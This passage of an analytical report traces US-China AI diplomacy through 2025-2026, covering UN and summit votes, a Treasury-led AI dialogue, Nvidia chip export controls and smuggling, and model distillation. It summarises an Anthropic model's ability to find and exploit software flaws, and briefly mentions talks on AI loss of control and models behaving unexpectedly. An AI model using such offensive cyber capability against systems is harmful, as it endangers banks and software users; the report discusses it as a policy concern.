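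Chinese officials presented the organisation mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share the technology with developing countries. As host, China would have an advantage in setting the agenda and choosing staff. The plan was slightly inconsistent with Beijing's insistence in Geneva that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. China could gain from the offer even if few governments joined, because it looked generous next to an American plan about winning. A year later China was still building up the organisation, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

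On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. He proposed an AI verification system that everyone could trust, although his administration refused international control of AI that same week. The treaty has no inspection arrangements of its own, so the proposal was ambitious, but Trump did not explain how the system would work.

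These positions are compatible if the American objection was to foreign officials having authority over American companies. Kratsios did not rule out a direct arrangement with Beijing, in which the United States could accept or refuse each term. Trump did not contradict him by agreeing to an AI dialogue with the Chinese president in May 2026.

The administration's distrust of the United Nations extended even to a scientific panel with no power over any company or government. The General Assembly had agreed in August 2025 to create the panel to assess evidence about AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

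### Davos, January 2026

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, Trump said of AI, "We're leading China by a lot," China Daily reported. He also offered technology companies quick approval to build their own nuclear power plants for their data centres. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a panel that globalisation had "failed the West". In discussions of AI, members of the US delegation focused on keeping infrastructure under American ownership and avoiding dependence on foreign digital supply chains.

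China's representative, Vice Premier He Lifeng, was much quieter. In his speech on 20 January, he recalled Xi's 2017 Davos speech and said that China had supported multilateralism and free trade ever since, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *He Lifeng Attends the World Economic Forum Annual Meeting and Visits Switzerland* (2026). In Asia Society's *Another Continent, Another Planet*, an analyst who attended called He Lifeng's speech "boilerplate" and saw a decline in Chinese interest. Beijing had sent its premier in 2024 and its executive vice premier in 2025, both of whom ranked above him.

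Participants had different impressions of how much China mattered at Davos. The Asia Society analyst found limited demand for discussion of the country, but a reporter for the Chinese business magazine Caixin Global thought China was tied to nearly every conclusion even though it started few conversations (*At Davos, Trump Dominates the Stage While China Shapes the Subtext*, 2026). A Scandinavian manufacturer told the Asia Society analyst that China was "unstoppable" and too cheap to compete with. Both accounts could be right if people discussed China informally while the programme focused on Greenland.

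He Lifeng's rank may also be a poor guide to Chinese intentions. He was the official who negotiated with the United States on trade, and he held talks in Davos with Treasury Secretary Bessent, according to Asia Society's *China 5* (2026). He also met the heads of Apple, JPMorgan Chase and several other American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Al-Monitor's *At Davos, China capitalizes on Trump’s mistakes* (2026). A more senior envoy might have drawn larger crowds, but he was the obvious person to send for meetings with American officials and executives.

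There is no sign that Bessent and He discussed AI in Davos. But they led the trade consultations that were continuing in private while Trump boasted on stage about the AI race, and the two governments later made their AI dialogue part of those consultations.

Some experts at Davos noticed the same contrast. China Daily's *Panelists* reports that speakers on a panel about where the two countries would end up said Washington and Beijing were moving towards practical risk management, with stronger communication channels and guardrails for crises. China Daily, as a Chinese state newspaper, had good reason to prefer this hopeful reading, but the agreements of the following months largely supported it.

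### The votes in Spain and India

On 4 and 5 February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third conference in a series on the responsible military use of AI. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed a list of twenty principles, but the United States and China did not.

The non-binding principles included human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that countries faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing limits whatever the other does, though both would gain if both accepted them. A government might want responsible limits on military AI but fear that its adversaries would ignore them.

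That is a better explanation for avoiding a binding ban than for refusing a voluntary list, since a country that signed in A Coruña could still have built whatever it wanted. The US and Chinese governments may have worried that even nonbinding wording would come to be treated as an expectation, or that other governments would quote it against them.

Two weeks later, both countries endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, along with more than eighty other governments and organisations. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and for wider access to the technology. Critics thought the text was too general to protect anyone. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, repeated at the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. He evidently did not consider the declaration a form of global governance.

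The table shows how the two governments responded to the main texts, with the earlier military conferences for comparison.

| Text or vote | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Military AI blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| AI summit statement, Paris | February 2025 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
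| Military AI principles, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Members of the UN scientific panel | February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| AI summit declaration, New Delhi | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China supported every civilian text but neither of the last two military ones, which suggests that it objects more to discussing its armed forces than to discussing AI. The United States endorsed both military texts under Biden, but under Trump it endorsed only the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and dealt largely with access and growth.

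Refusals at large conferences have not reliably predicted what the US or China would discuss in private. In February 2026, both turned down the A Coruña principle of human responsibility for weapons in front of eighty governments. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November that year, Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. If his unconfirmed account is true, the two leaders were more willing to agree to this with each other than to sign it at the conference.

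### Reported walkouts at the World Economic Forum

The Élysée dinner was not a Forum event. English and Chinese press coverage of the Forum's meetings, including Davos and the summer meeting in China (Summer Davos), contains no report of an American delegation walking out of a Chinese session.

The 2026 summer meeting took place in Dalian from 23 to 25 June, and Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening. *Summer Davos reaffirms openness and cooperation amid global uncertainty* (Chen, Yin and Li, 2026) describes lively discussions and calls for more openness, and mentions no walkout. It appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which might well have left out an embarrassing protest. But foreign news organisations were there too, and Asharq Al-Awsat's report on the meeting's two main themes, *Geopolitics and AI in Spotlight at China’s ‘Summer Davos’*, doesn't mention a walkout either.

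On 25 June, a panel in Dalian discussed the future of US–China relations. Leslie Vinjamuri, head of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, chaired it, and the speakers included Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, as shown in the photo series *Experts discuss future trajectory of China-U.S. relations at 2026 Summer Davos* (Ecns.cn, 2026). Graham Allison, a Harvard professor who has long studied the risk of war between the two countries, was also in Dalian. He said both countries recognised that some uses of AI could harm them both, according to Cao's *‘Looming dangers’ under China-US ties* (2026).

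It is harder to be sure that nobody slipped out of a session. The Forum livestreams many of them, including one on China's approach to AI at the previous summer's meeting, listed in the World Economic Forum's *Understanding China's Approach to AI* (2025). But the cameras usually point at the stage, so one official leaving a back row would attract little notice, though a whole delegation leaving in protest would be much harder to miss.

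People may be confusing such a story with two other episodes. At a Davos dinner on 20 January 2026, Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, left during a speech in which Lutnick heavily criticised Europe. Some guests heckled him, and the host, Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock, ended the evening before dessert. The Standard's *Lagarde walks out of Lutnick speech in Davos critical of Europe* attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the event. The incident was between a European and an American official and did not involve China.

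The other is a disputed report that Chinese delegates left the hall at the May 2022 Davos meeting around the time of a video address by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Even if accurate, the report concerns a Chinese delegation and the war in Ukraine.

### How to read an early exit

A politician may leave a room as a planned signal, out of irritation, or because it is time to go. Planned protests are usually easy to recognise because the organisers want people to see them. In September 2025, for example, delegates from dozens of countries walked out of the UN General Assembly as Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, came up to speak. They left together, on camera, before he had said anything to provoke them.

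Vance left a private dinner while the reporters assigned to him were elsewhere, and his staff did not publicise his departure. It therefore seems unlikely that he meant it as a public snub to China, particularly as he had a televised speech the next morning. He could have meant the gesture only for Zhang and the other guests. In that case, his aides would probably have known beforehand, and one of them might eventually say so.

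The most useful evidence would be when Vance's departure was arranged, since someone must have told his motorcade drivers and security detail when to be ready. If the exit was agreed that afternoon, its timing during Zhang's speech was probably a coincidence. A hurried call during the speech would support Seux's account. Macron's protocol staff would know whether Vance had warned them that he could not stay, and other guests could say whether he had sat through earlier speeches and whether any Americans remained at the table.

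On the present evidence, a planned public signal is the least likely explanation. Irritation and an early night are both plausible, though Seux's account makes irritation somewhat more likely. The departure did not stop the two governments from negotiating. Three months later, Bessent and He Lifeng met in Geneva and agreed to suspend most of the tariffs their countries had imposed on each other that spring.

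## Why Washington and Beijing returned to talks in spring 2026

The Trump administration at first treated AI safety rules as a burden on American companies. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that required developers to show the government their safety test results before releasing a model, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. His officials became much more worried in April 2026, when an American company announced a model that it considered too dangerous to release.

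### What Mythos could do

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone unnoticed for 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times.

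In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) judged that the FFmpeg flaw, though old, would be hard to use in an attack. Mythos Preview's success at turning flaws into working attacks was more alarming. Anthropic's previous best model had done this with flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment.

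Attackers would need little skill or money. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system and had a complete attack by the next morning. Running the model on OpenBSD a thousand times cost less than $20,000 in total, which a criminal gang could afford.

Security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. Anthropic therefore gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It hoped they could repair flaws before other AI developers had similar models.

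Mythos's ability to attack software came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for that purpose. Every leading laboratory, including those in China, was pursuing the same improvements.

### Alarm in the two capitals

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Wall Street's largest banks to the Treasury. They included the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials feared for the whole financial system and were not just continuing the administration's dispute with Anthropic. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to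 Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). By mid-May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to fix their weaknesses.

Bessent also privately advised that the government review future models before release, the Los Angeles Times reported. The industry protested, and the White House promised that any review would be voluntary. Trump's executive order in June kept review voluntary. It encourages developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, according to Asia Society. Mythos had changed the administration's view of the danger more than its view of regulation. The administration could therefore hardly demand that China impose compulsory checks on its companies when it would not impose them on American ones.

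There is less evidence of alarm in Beijing before the summit, and some of it comes from Americans. US officials told the Los Angeles Times that both governments were worried. Remler, the former State Department official who attended the Geneva talks, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

Most of the Chinese evidence comes from later in the year. On 16 June, nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended a seminar on the financial risks of Mythos, according to Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026). The organisers included CISS, the Tsinghua centre that had long taken part in unofficial talks with Americans. In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cited a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive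 weapon and resented Anthropic's refusal to give China access.

Bessent worried that criminals or terrorists would get hold of such a model, while Chinese officials worried about what the US government might do with one. The National Security Agency, which conducts much of America's electronic espionage, was already testing Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Anthropic had accused Beijing of using Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. An agreement about criminals' use of AI would not settle the Chinese officials' concern or Anthropic's accusation.

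#### Was Mythos the cause?

The officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had prompted the contacts. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* likewise says the model apparently "spooked officials" into opening a dialogue. But Trump and Xi had already named AI as a promising area for cooperation when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). Trump's visit to Beijing would have gone ahead without Mythos. The model best explains why AI's dangers became urgent that spring, after the administration had for more than a year ignored Sullivan's advice to continue the talks.

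China's progress made the problem harder for Washington to handle alone. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* collects several estimates of China's lag. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the gap with Mythos at six to twelve months, and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had reportedly found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. On those estimates, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos would provide only a little time before Chinese models matched it. Reviewing American models before release could also help Chinese companies catch up, so Washington had a commercial reason to want similar checks in China.

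### Quiet contacts before the visit

Before the summit, three American researchers made an unofficial visit to China to discuss the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Two of them had worked on technology policy in government. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), the three, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, describe six days of meetings in Shanghai and Beijing from 22 April. They spoke at two conferences and met Chinese researchers, officials and company representatives in private. Kelly presented a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting early signs of loss of control. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks, but they do not claim to have set the summit's agenda.

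On 23 April, the White House accused China of stealing American AI. *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry rejected the accusation the next day. That same day, a US Treasury official told the media that the presidents would discuss AI safety and threats from non-state actors, according to Geopolitechs. Neither government took AI off the summit agenda over the dispute.

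The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of the plans on 6 May. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, which summarises it, the two governments were considering regular meetings on:

- AI models that behave in unexpected ways
- autonomous weapons
- attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools, which would include open-weight models

They were also discussing an AI hotline. Bessent led the preparations for the United States, and China had so far involved Liao Min, a vice finance minister. Citing the same newspaper report, Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI* says Beijing had not yet chosen Bessent's counterpart, so Liao may have been preparing talks that someone else would lead. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

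Neither government denied the Journal's report. When asked on 7 May who would lead the talks for China, the foreign ministry said it had no information to give. The Fudan scholars took this restraint as a sign that diplomats were working on AI, but it is weak evidence because spokespeople often answer this way. Three days later, American officials told reporters that they wanted to "open up a conversation" in Beijing and see whether to set up a channel. One said they had not yet decided what form it would take (Shapero and Nazzaro, 2026, *Trump, Xi to huddle in China as AI race heats up*). This plan was more modest than the regular meetings the Journal had described.

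Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in South Korea on 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Beijing. Bessent and China's commerce ministry each described the meeting as about economics and trade, and neither mentioned AI. On the same day, Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) listed the concrete results Washington wanted: supplies of rare earths, a board to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, and Chinese purchases. It did not list AI among them, although AI was on the summit's agenda.

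### What each government said about the summit

The presidents held their main meeting on 14 May. In an interview that day, quoted in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices. The purpose was to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. He later called the planned AI talks one of the summit's three most important achievements and suggested they could begin within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

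Trump was less enthusiastic. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed AI and that he wanted "some guardrails". He added that these were hard to introduce while the two countries were competing. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces both interviews. The Chinese foreign ministry's short statement of 19 May, in response to a reporter's question, gave no details of the agenda.

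| Point | Trump and Bessent | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Did the presidents discuss AI? | Yes | Yes, in "constructive exchanges" |
| What will follow? | Talks and a protocol on best practices | A dialogue between the two governments |
| What is it for? | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | Developing AI and improving its governance |
| Will there be guardrails? | Bessent said the two sides were discussing them; Trump was unsure | No mention |
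| Who is ahead? | The United States, "by a lot" according to Trump | Both are leading AI powers |
| When will talks start? | In four to eight weeks, according to Bessent | No date |

Both accounts say that the presidents discussed AI and that their governments would talk about it. Bessent is the only source for the protocol and its purpose. Neither account mentions autonomous weapons, one of the three reported subjects. Asia Society noted that by June Washington had still not issued a formal statement to match the Chinese one. The dialogue opened in September, later than Bessent had predicted.

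#### "We are in the lead"

Bessent said the United States could have these discussions "because we are in the lead", and that they would not be happening if China were as far ahead. This claim was politically useful because it presented an offer to talk as a sign of strength, but it is a weak explanation. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved little. A country that had fallen behind would have at least as much reason to want limits on its rival.

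Some Chinese observers believe nearly the opposite, that Washington seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming, according to Geopolitechs. The spring of 2026 fits this theory a little better, because American officials became interested in talks when China seemed only months from having a similar model. But Mythos explains the timing better than this theory does, because China had already been close behind for some time.

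The size of the American lead depends on the measure. In March the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Two models that seem about equally helpful to ordinary users may still differ greatly in how well they can attack software.

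Bessent also said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Beijing was unlikely to accept talks on that basis. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, wrote on the day of the interview that China would exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

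The focus on non-state actors was easier for both governments to accept because it did not cover their own military and intelligence uses of AI. But a serious rule against letting criminals obtain powerful models would require a bigger change from Chinese developers, who release open-weight models, than from American companies, which can refuse suspicious customers. Cai seems to have anticipated this when she warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models.

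### Could these talks do better than Geneva?

Singer, the Carnegie specialist who blamed Geneva's failure on mismatched delegations, argued just before the summit that a more useful conversation had become possible. He saw signs that the Chinese now took extreme risks seriously too. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

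Singer wanted the two governments to start by discussing how to test models. He thought they could compare ways of organising red teams, groups of testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts that extract sensitive information or share specialist biological knowledge that might make a model more dangerous. He advised the US government to work closely with AI companies, partly so that officials would not give away secrets by accident. He also opposed any revival of the "chips for safety" deal.

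His plan is sensible, but his evidence comes mainly from Chinese laboratories. Chinese scientists had signed warnings about loss of control before the Geneva talks, but the warnings made little difference to what Chinese diplomats said there. Better tests in Shanghai would help only if Beijing sent people who understood the tests and were allowed to speak.

Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told reporters that Beijing had used the earlier meetings mainly to gather information about the United States, often sending diplomats without technical expertise. If Beijing sent technical experts this time, she said, "that's how we'll know that that's actually real". This is a good test of whether China wants a technical discussion, but experts can also gather information, probably better than diplomats can.

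Other sceptics doubted that AI talks were worth much. According to the Fudan scholars, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, thought technology dialogues with China involved a lot of process and little substance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, accepted that talks could help relations but wanted even tighter chip controls alongside them. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he also wanted safety agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American AI.

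The sceptics had a strong argument after the summit, because the two governments announced no shared test, no definition of a dangerous model and no duty to report an accident. Ten days later, a second Fudan team acknowledged a gap between the results and expectations. But the presidents met for two days and also had Taiwan and trade to discuss, so they could hardly have settled the details of model testing. The lack of a technical agreement shows that the hard work had not begun, which Singer would not dispute.

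Some Chinese sceptics feared that joint testing could become a way to spy on Chinese companies, especially if inspectors could examine a model's code and parameters. Others doubted that an agreement would survive Congress or the next American election, according to Geopolitechs. The Geneva dialogue had lapsed after an earlier change of government in Washington.

### From the State Department to the Treasury

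In Geneva, the National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side. By May 2026 the Treasury had taken over, mainly because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had put Bessent in charge of. The trade teams already met often, so the two governments had a working channel. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, had also moved to an advisory role in March, and Bessent had become personally involved through the warnings to banks.

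The main advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent is close to Trump and regularly meets He Lifeng, so a proposal could quickly reach people with the power to approve it. The talks may also be harder to abandon. In 2024 either government could let the AI dialogue lapse without losing anything else, but both want the trade consultations to continue.

The same connection makes it easier to bargain with safety. Officials who are already trading tariff cuts for soybean purchases may well be tempted to trade safety promises for chips, the deal Singer warned against. The Fudan scholars expected the dialogue to lean towards trade and export controls. But the Commerce Department, not Bessent, controls chip sales, so he could end up negotiating over something he has no authority to give.

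The Treasury also has few people who know how to test an AI model. Bessent's small staff would need help from CAISI, but in April the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because Burns had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations, according to Asia Society. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, could also help. It has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024.

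Asia Society argues that the Geneva dialogue lapsed mainly because the officials running it lacked technical capacity and authority over advanced models. Without a better arrangement, it warns, the presidents' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". This probably overstates the role of staffing, given the dispute over chips. But the warning still applies to the Treasury, because it has no more expertise than the Geneva team's successors would have had, even though it has more influence with the president.

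Finance ministries can reasonably discuss attacks on banks, but they are poorly suited to discussing autonomous weapons because neither Bessent nor a Chinese vice finance minister commands military forces. Serious talks on those weapons would need the Pentagon and the Chinese military, and reports of the spring contacts mentioned neither. In July, people familiar with the plans told Reuters that Bessent would lead the American delegation, but the governments had still not settled the other participants or the agenda, according to Quartz (2026).

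## Public disputes over chips, copied models and rival conferences in 2026

While Bessent prepared the AI dialogue, other American officials tightened chip controls and accused Chinese companies of copying American models. Several of China's leading technology companies declined to meet advisers to the US Congress. Either government could have called off the talks over any of these disputes. An argument over chips had already spoiled the 2024 meeting in Geneva.

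### What the chip controls restrict

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the best of them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, whose policy was to refuse licences for powerful chips by default.

Trump relaxed that policy for Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200. He announced the change after meeting Xi in 2025 and after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Since 15 January 2026 the bureau has judged applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

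The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets two ceilings. A chip's total processing performance must be below 21,000. To get that figure, the bureau multiplies the operations a chip can perform, in trillions a second, by the number of bits in each. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can fetch data, must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau still presumes that it will refuse anything faster. For a chip under both ceilings, the exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

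- American customers will not wait longer because of the sale
- total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep out barred users, including those who connect remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States

The 50% cap lets Chinese purchases grow along with American ones. It is meant to keep China behind, not to stop its companies from training large models.

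A Taiwanese company makes the H200, so chips bound for China first go to the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

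Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

China's own restrictions may be part of the explanation. Beijing had limited imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, AsiaOne reported. Several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong cannot all have been part of that quarter's $2.4 billion in sales, because that would mean a price of $4,000 a chip, far below the usual one. But even if the figure of 600,000 is much too high, Beijing was holding back a large share of the chips that Washington had agreed to sell. An American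 offer of more H200s would therefore probably have won few safety promises from China in the autumn of 2026.

### Amodei and Huang on selling to China

Five days after the new rule took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked the policy at Davos. "I think this is crazy," he said, comparing sales of advanced AI chips to China to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He argued that the United States was years ahead in making chips and that export restrictions were "the thing that is holding them back" (Jordamøn, *The AI Debate at Davos*, 2026). Amodei was criticising one of his company's backers, as Nvidia has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. He also stood to gain from restrictions, because Chinese developers compete with Anthropic.

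Huang, who was also in Davos that week, has long taken the opposite view. He thinks China will build its own chips if it cannot buy American ones. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In written remarks to Congress in December, he accepted some limits for national security but said a complete ban would give Chinese rivals such as Huawei an opening. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that he has a financial reason to say this. He had earlier complained that a Chinese market worth $50 billion was "effectively closed to U.S. industry".

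Huang's argument works only if Chinese companies keep buying Nvidia chips when they can, which would leave Huawei short of customers and money. Beijing's import limits are strong evidence against this, because they protected Chinese chipmakers even when Washington was willing to sell.

Amodei's argument depends on the controls depriving Chinese developers of computing power. They do to some extent, since the developers complain about the shortage, but smuggling and rented chips reduce the effect. Amodei also expects the next few years of AI to be decisive, so a delay matters a great deal to him even if China eventually catches up, while Huang is concerned with who will supply the world's data centres after that.

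Both sides were arguing about commerce and military advantage, which chips affect more directly than they affect safety. A longer American lead might give US laboratories more time to test their models, but only if they chose to use it for that.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies that cannot buy restricted chips may get them through subsidiaries or intermediaries abroad, or rent time on them in foreign data centres. The US Commerce Department acted against both methods in 2026.

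On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. The Bureau let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, called the guidance a rare weekend release.

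On 16 November the department issued a rule on rental that requires overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries to identify the final users. Sellers also need additional licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that Trump left the same day for the trip on which he expected to meet Xi. The new restriction did not prevent the meeting, which took place in Shenzhen three days later.

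Relations with Beijing may have affected enforcement of the export controls more than the reverse. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension between the Treasury and Commerce departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

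The Commerce and Justice departments gave a more favourable account, saying that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and sent agents to inspect Megaspeed the following month, before the Justice Department took the lead. Both accounts may be accurate, because a department can investigate a company for a long time without restricting it. If Trump's guess is right, the administration treated a suspected smuggler leniently to protect its relations with Beijing.

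#### Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang resigned in November after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, with Trump's support. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

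He blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow and said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road", among the customers of Nvidia's customers. He insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the export controls and never knowingly diverted a chip. He said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating.

Huang's description of Nvidia's inspections shows how hard the controls are to enforce. Chips usually reach a data centre inside computers that may stay in their boxes for weeks or months. Nvidia tried to check Megaspeed's shipments, but Huang said the company came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want every box inspected. Nvidia's chief lawyer then barred further sales. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the lawyer had given contradictory testimony the day before, so Nvidia's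 handling of the case is still in doubt.

Huang's admission is credible because it hurt his case for selling more chips to China. But he gave no figure, so it is impossible to say whether smuggling supplies a few Chinese laboratories or a large part of the industry. His denial that Nvidia broke the law deserves less weight because the Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed.

The Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of lying to the public and to investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Members of both parties support the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would tighten the controls. One proposal before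 the Senate would let Congress review licences for advanced chips sold to China. If it passed, Bessent could not credibly offer chips to Beijing even if Trump wanted him to. The two governments have so far kept chips out of the AI dialogue.

### How one model learns from another

A developer short of chips can save some computing by distilling a stronger model. It collects difficult questions, sends them to the stronger model (the "teacher") through the ordinary paid service, and saves the answers, without ever seeing the teacher's code or parameters. Staff or software then discard the poor answers. The developer uses the rest to train a weaker "student" model, adjusting its parameters so that it becomes more likely to give the teacher's answers. After enough examples, the student can answer new questions of the same kind.

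Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of distillation was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

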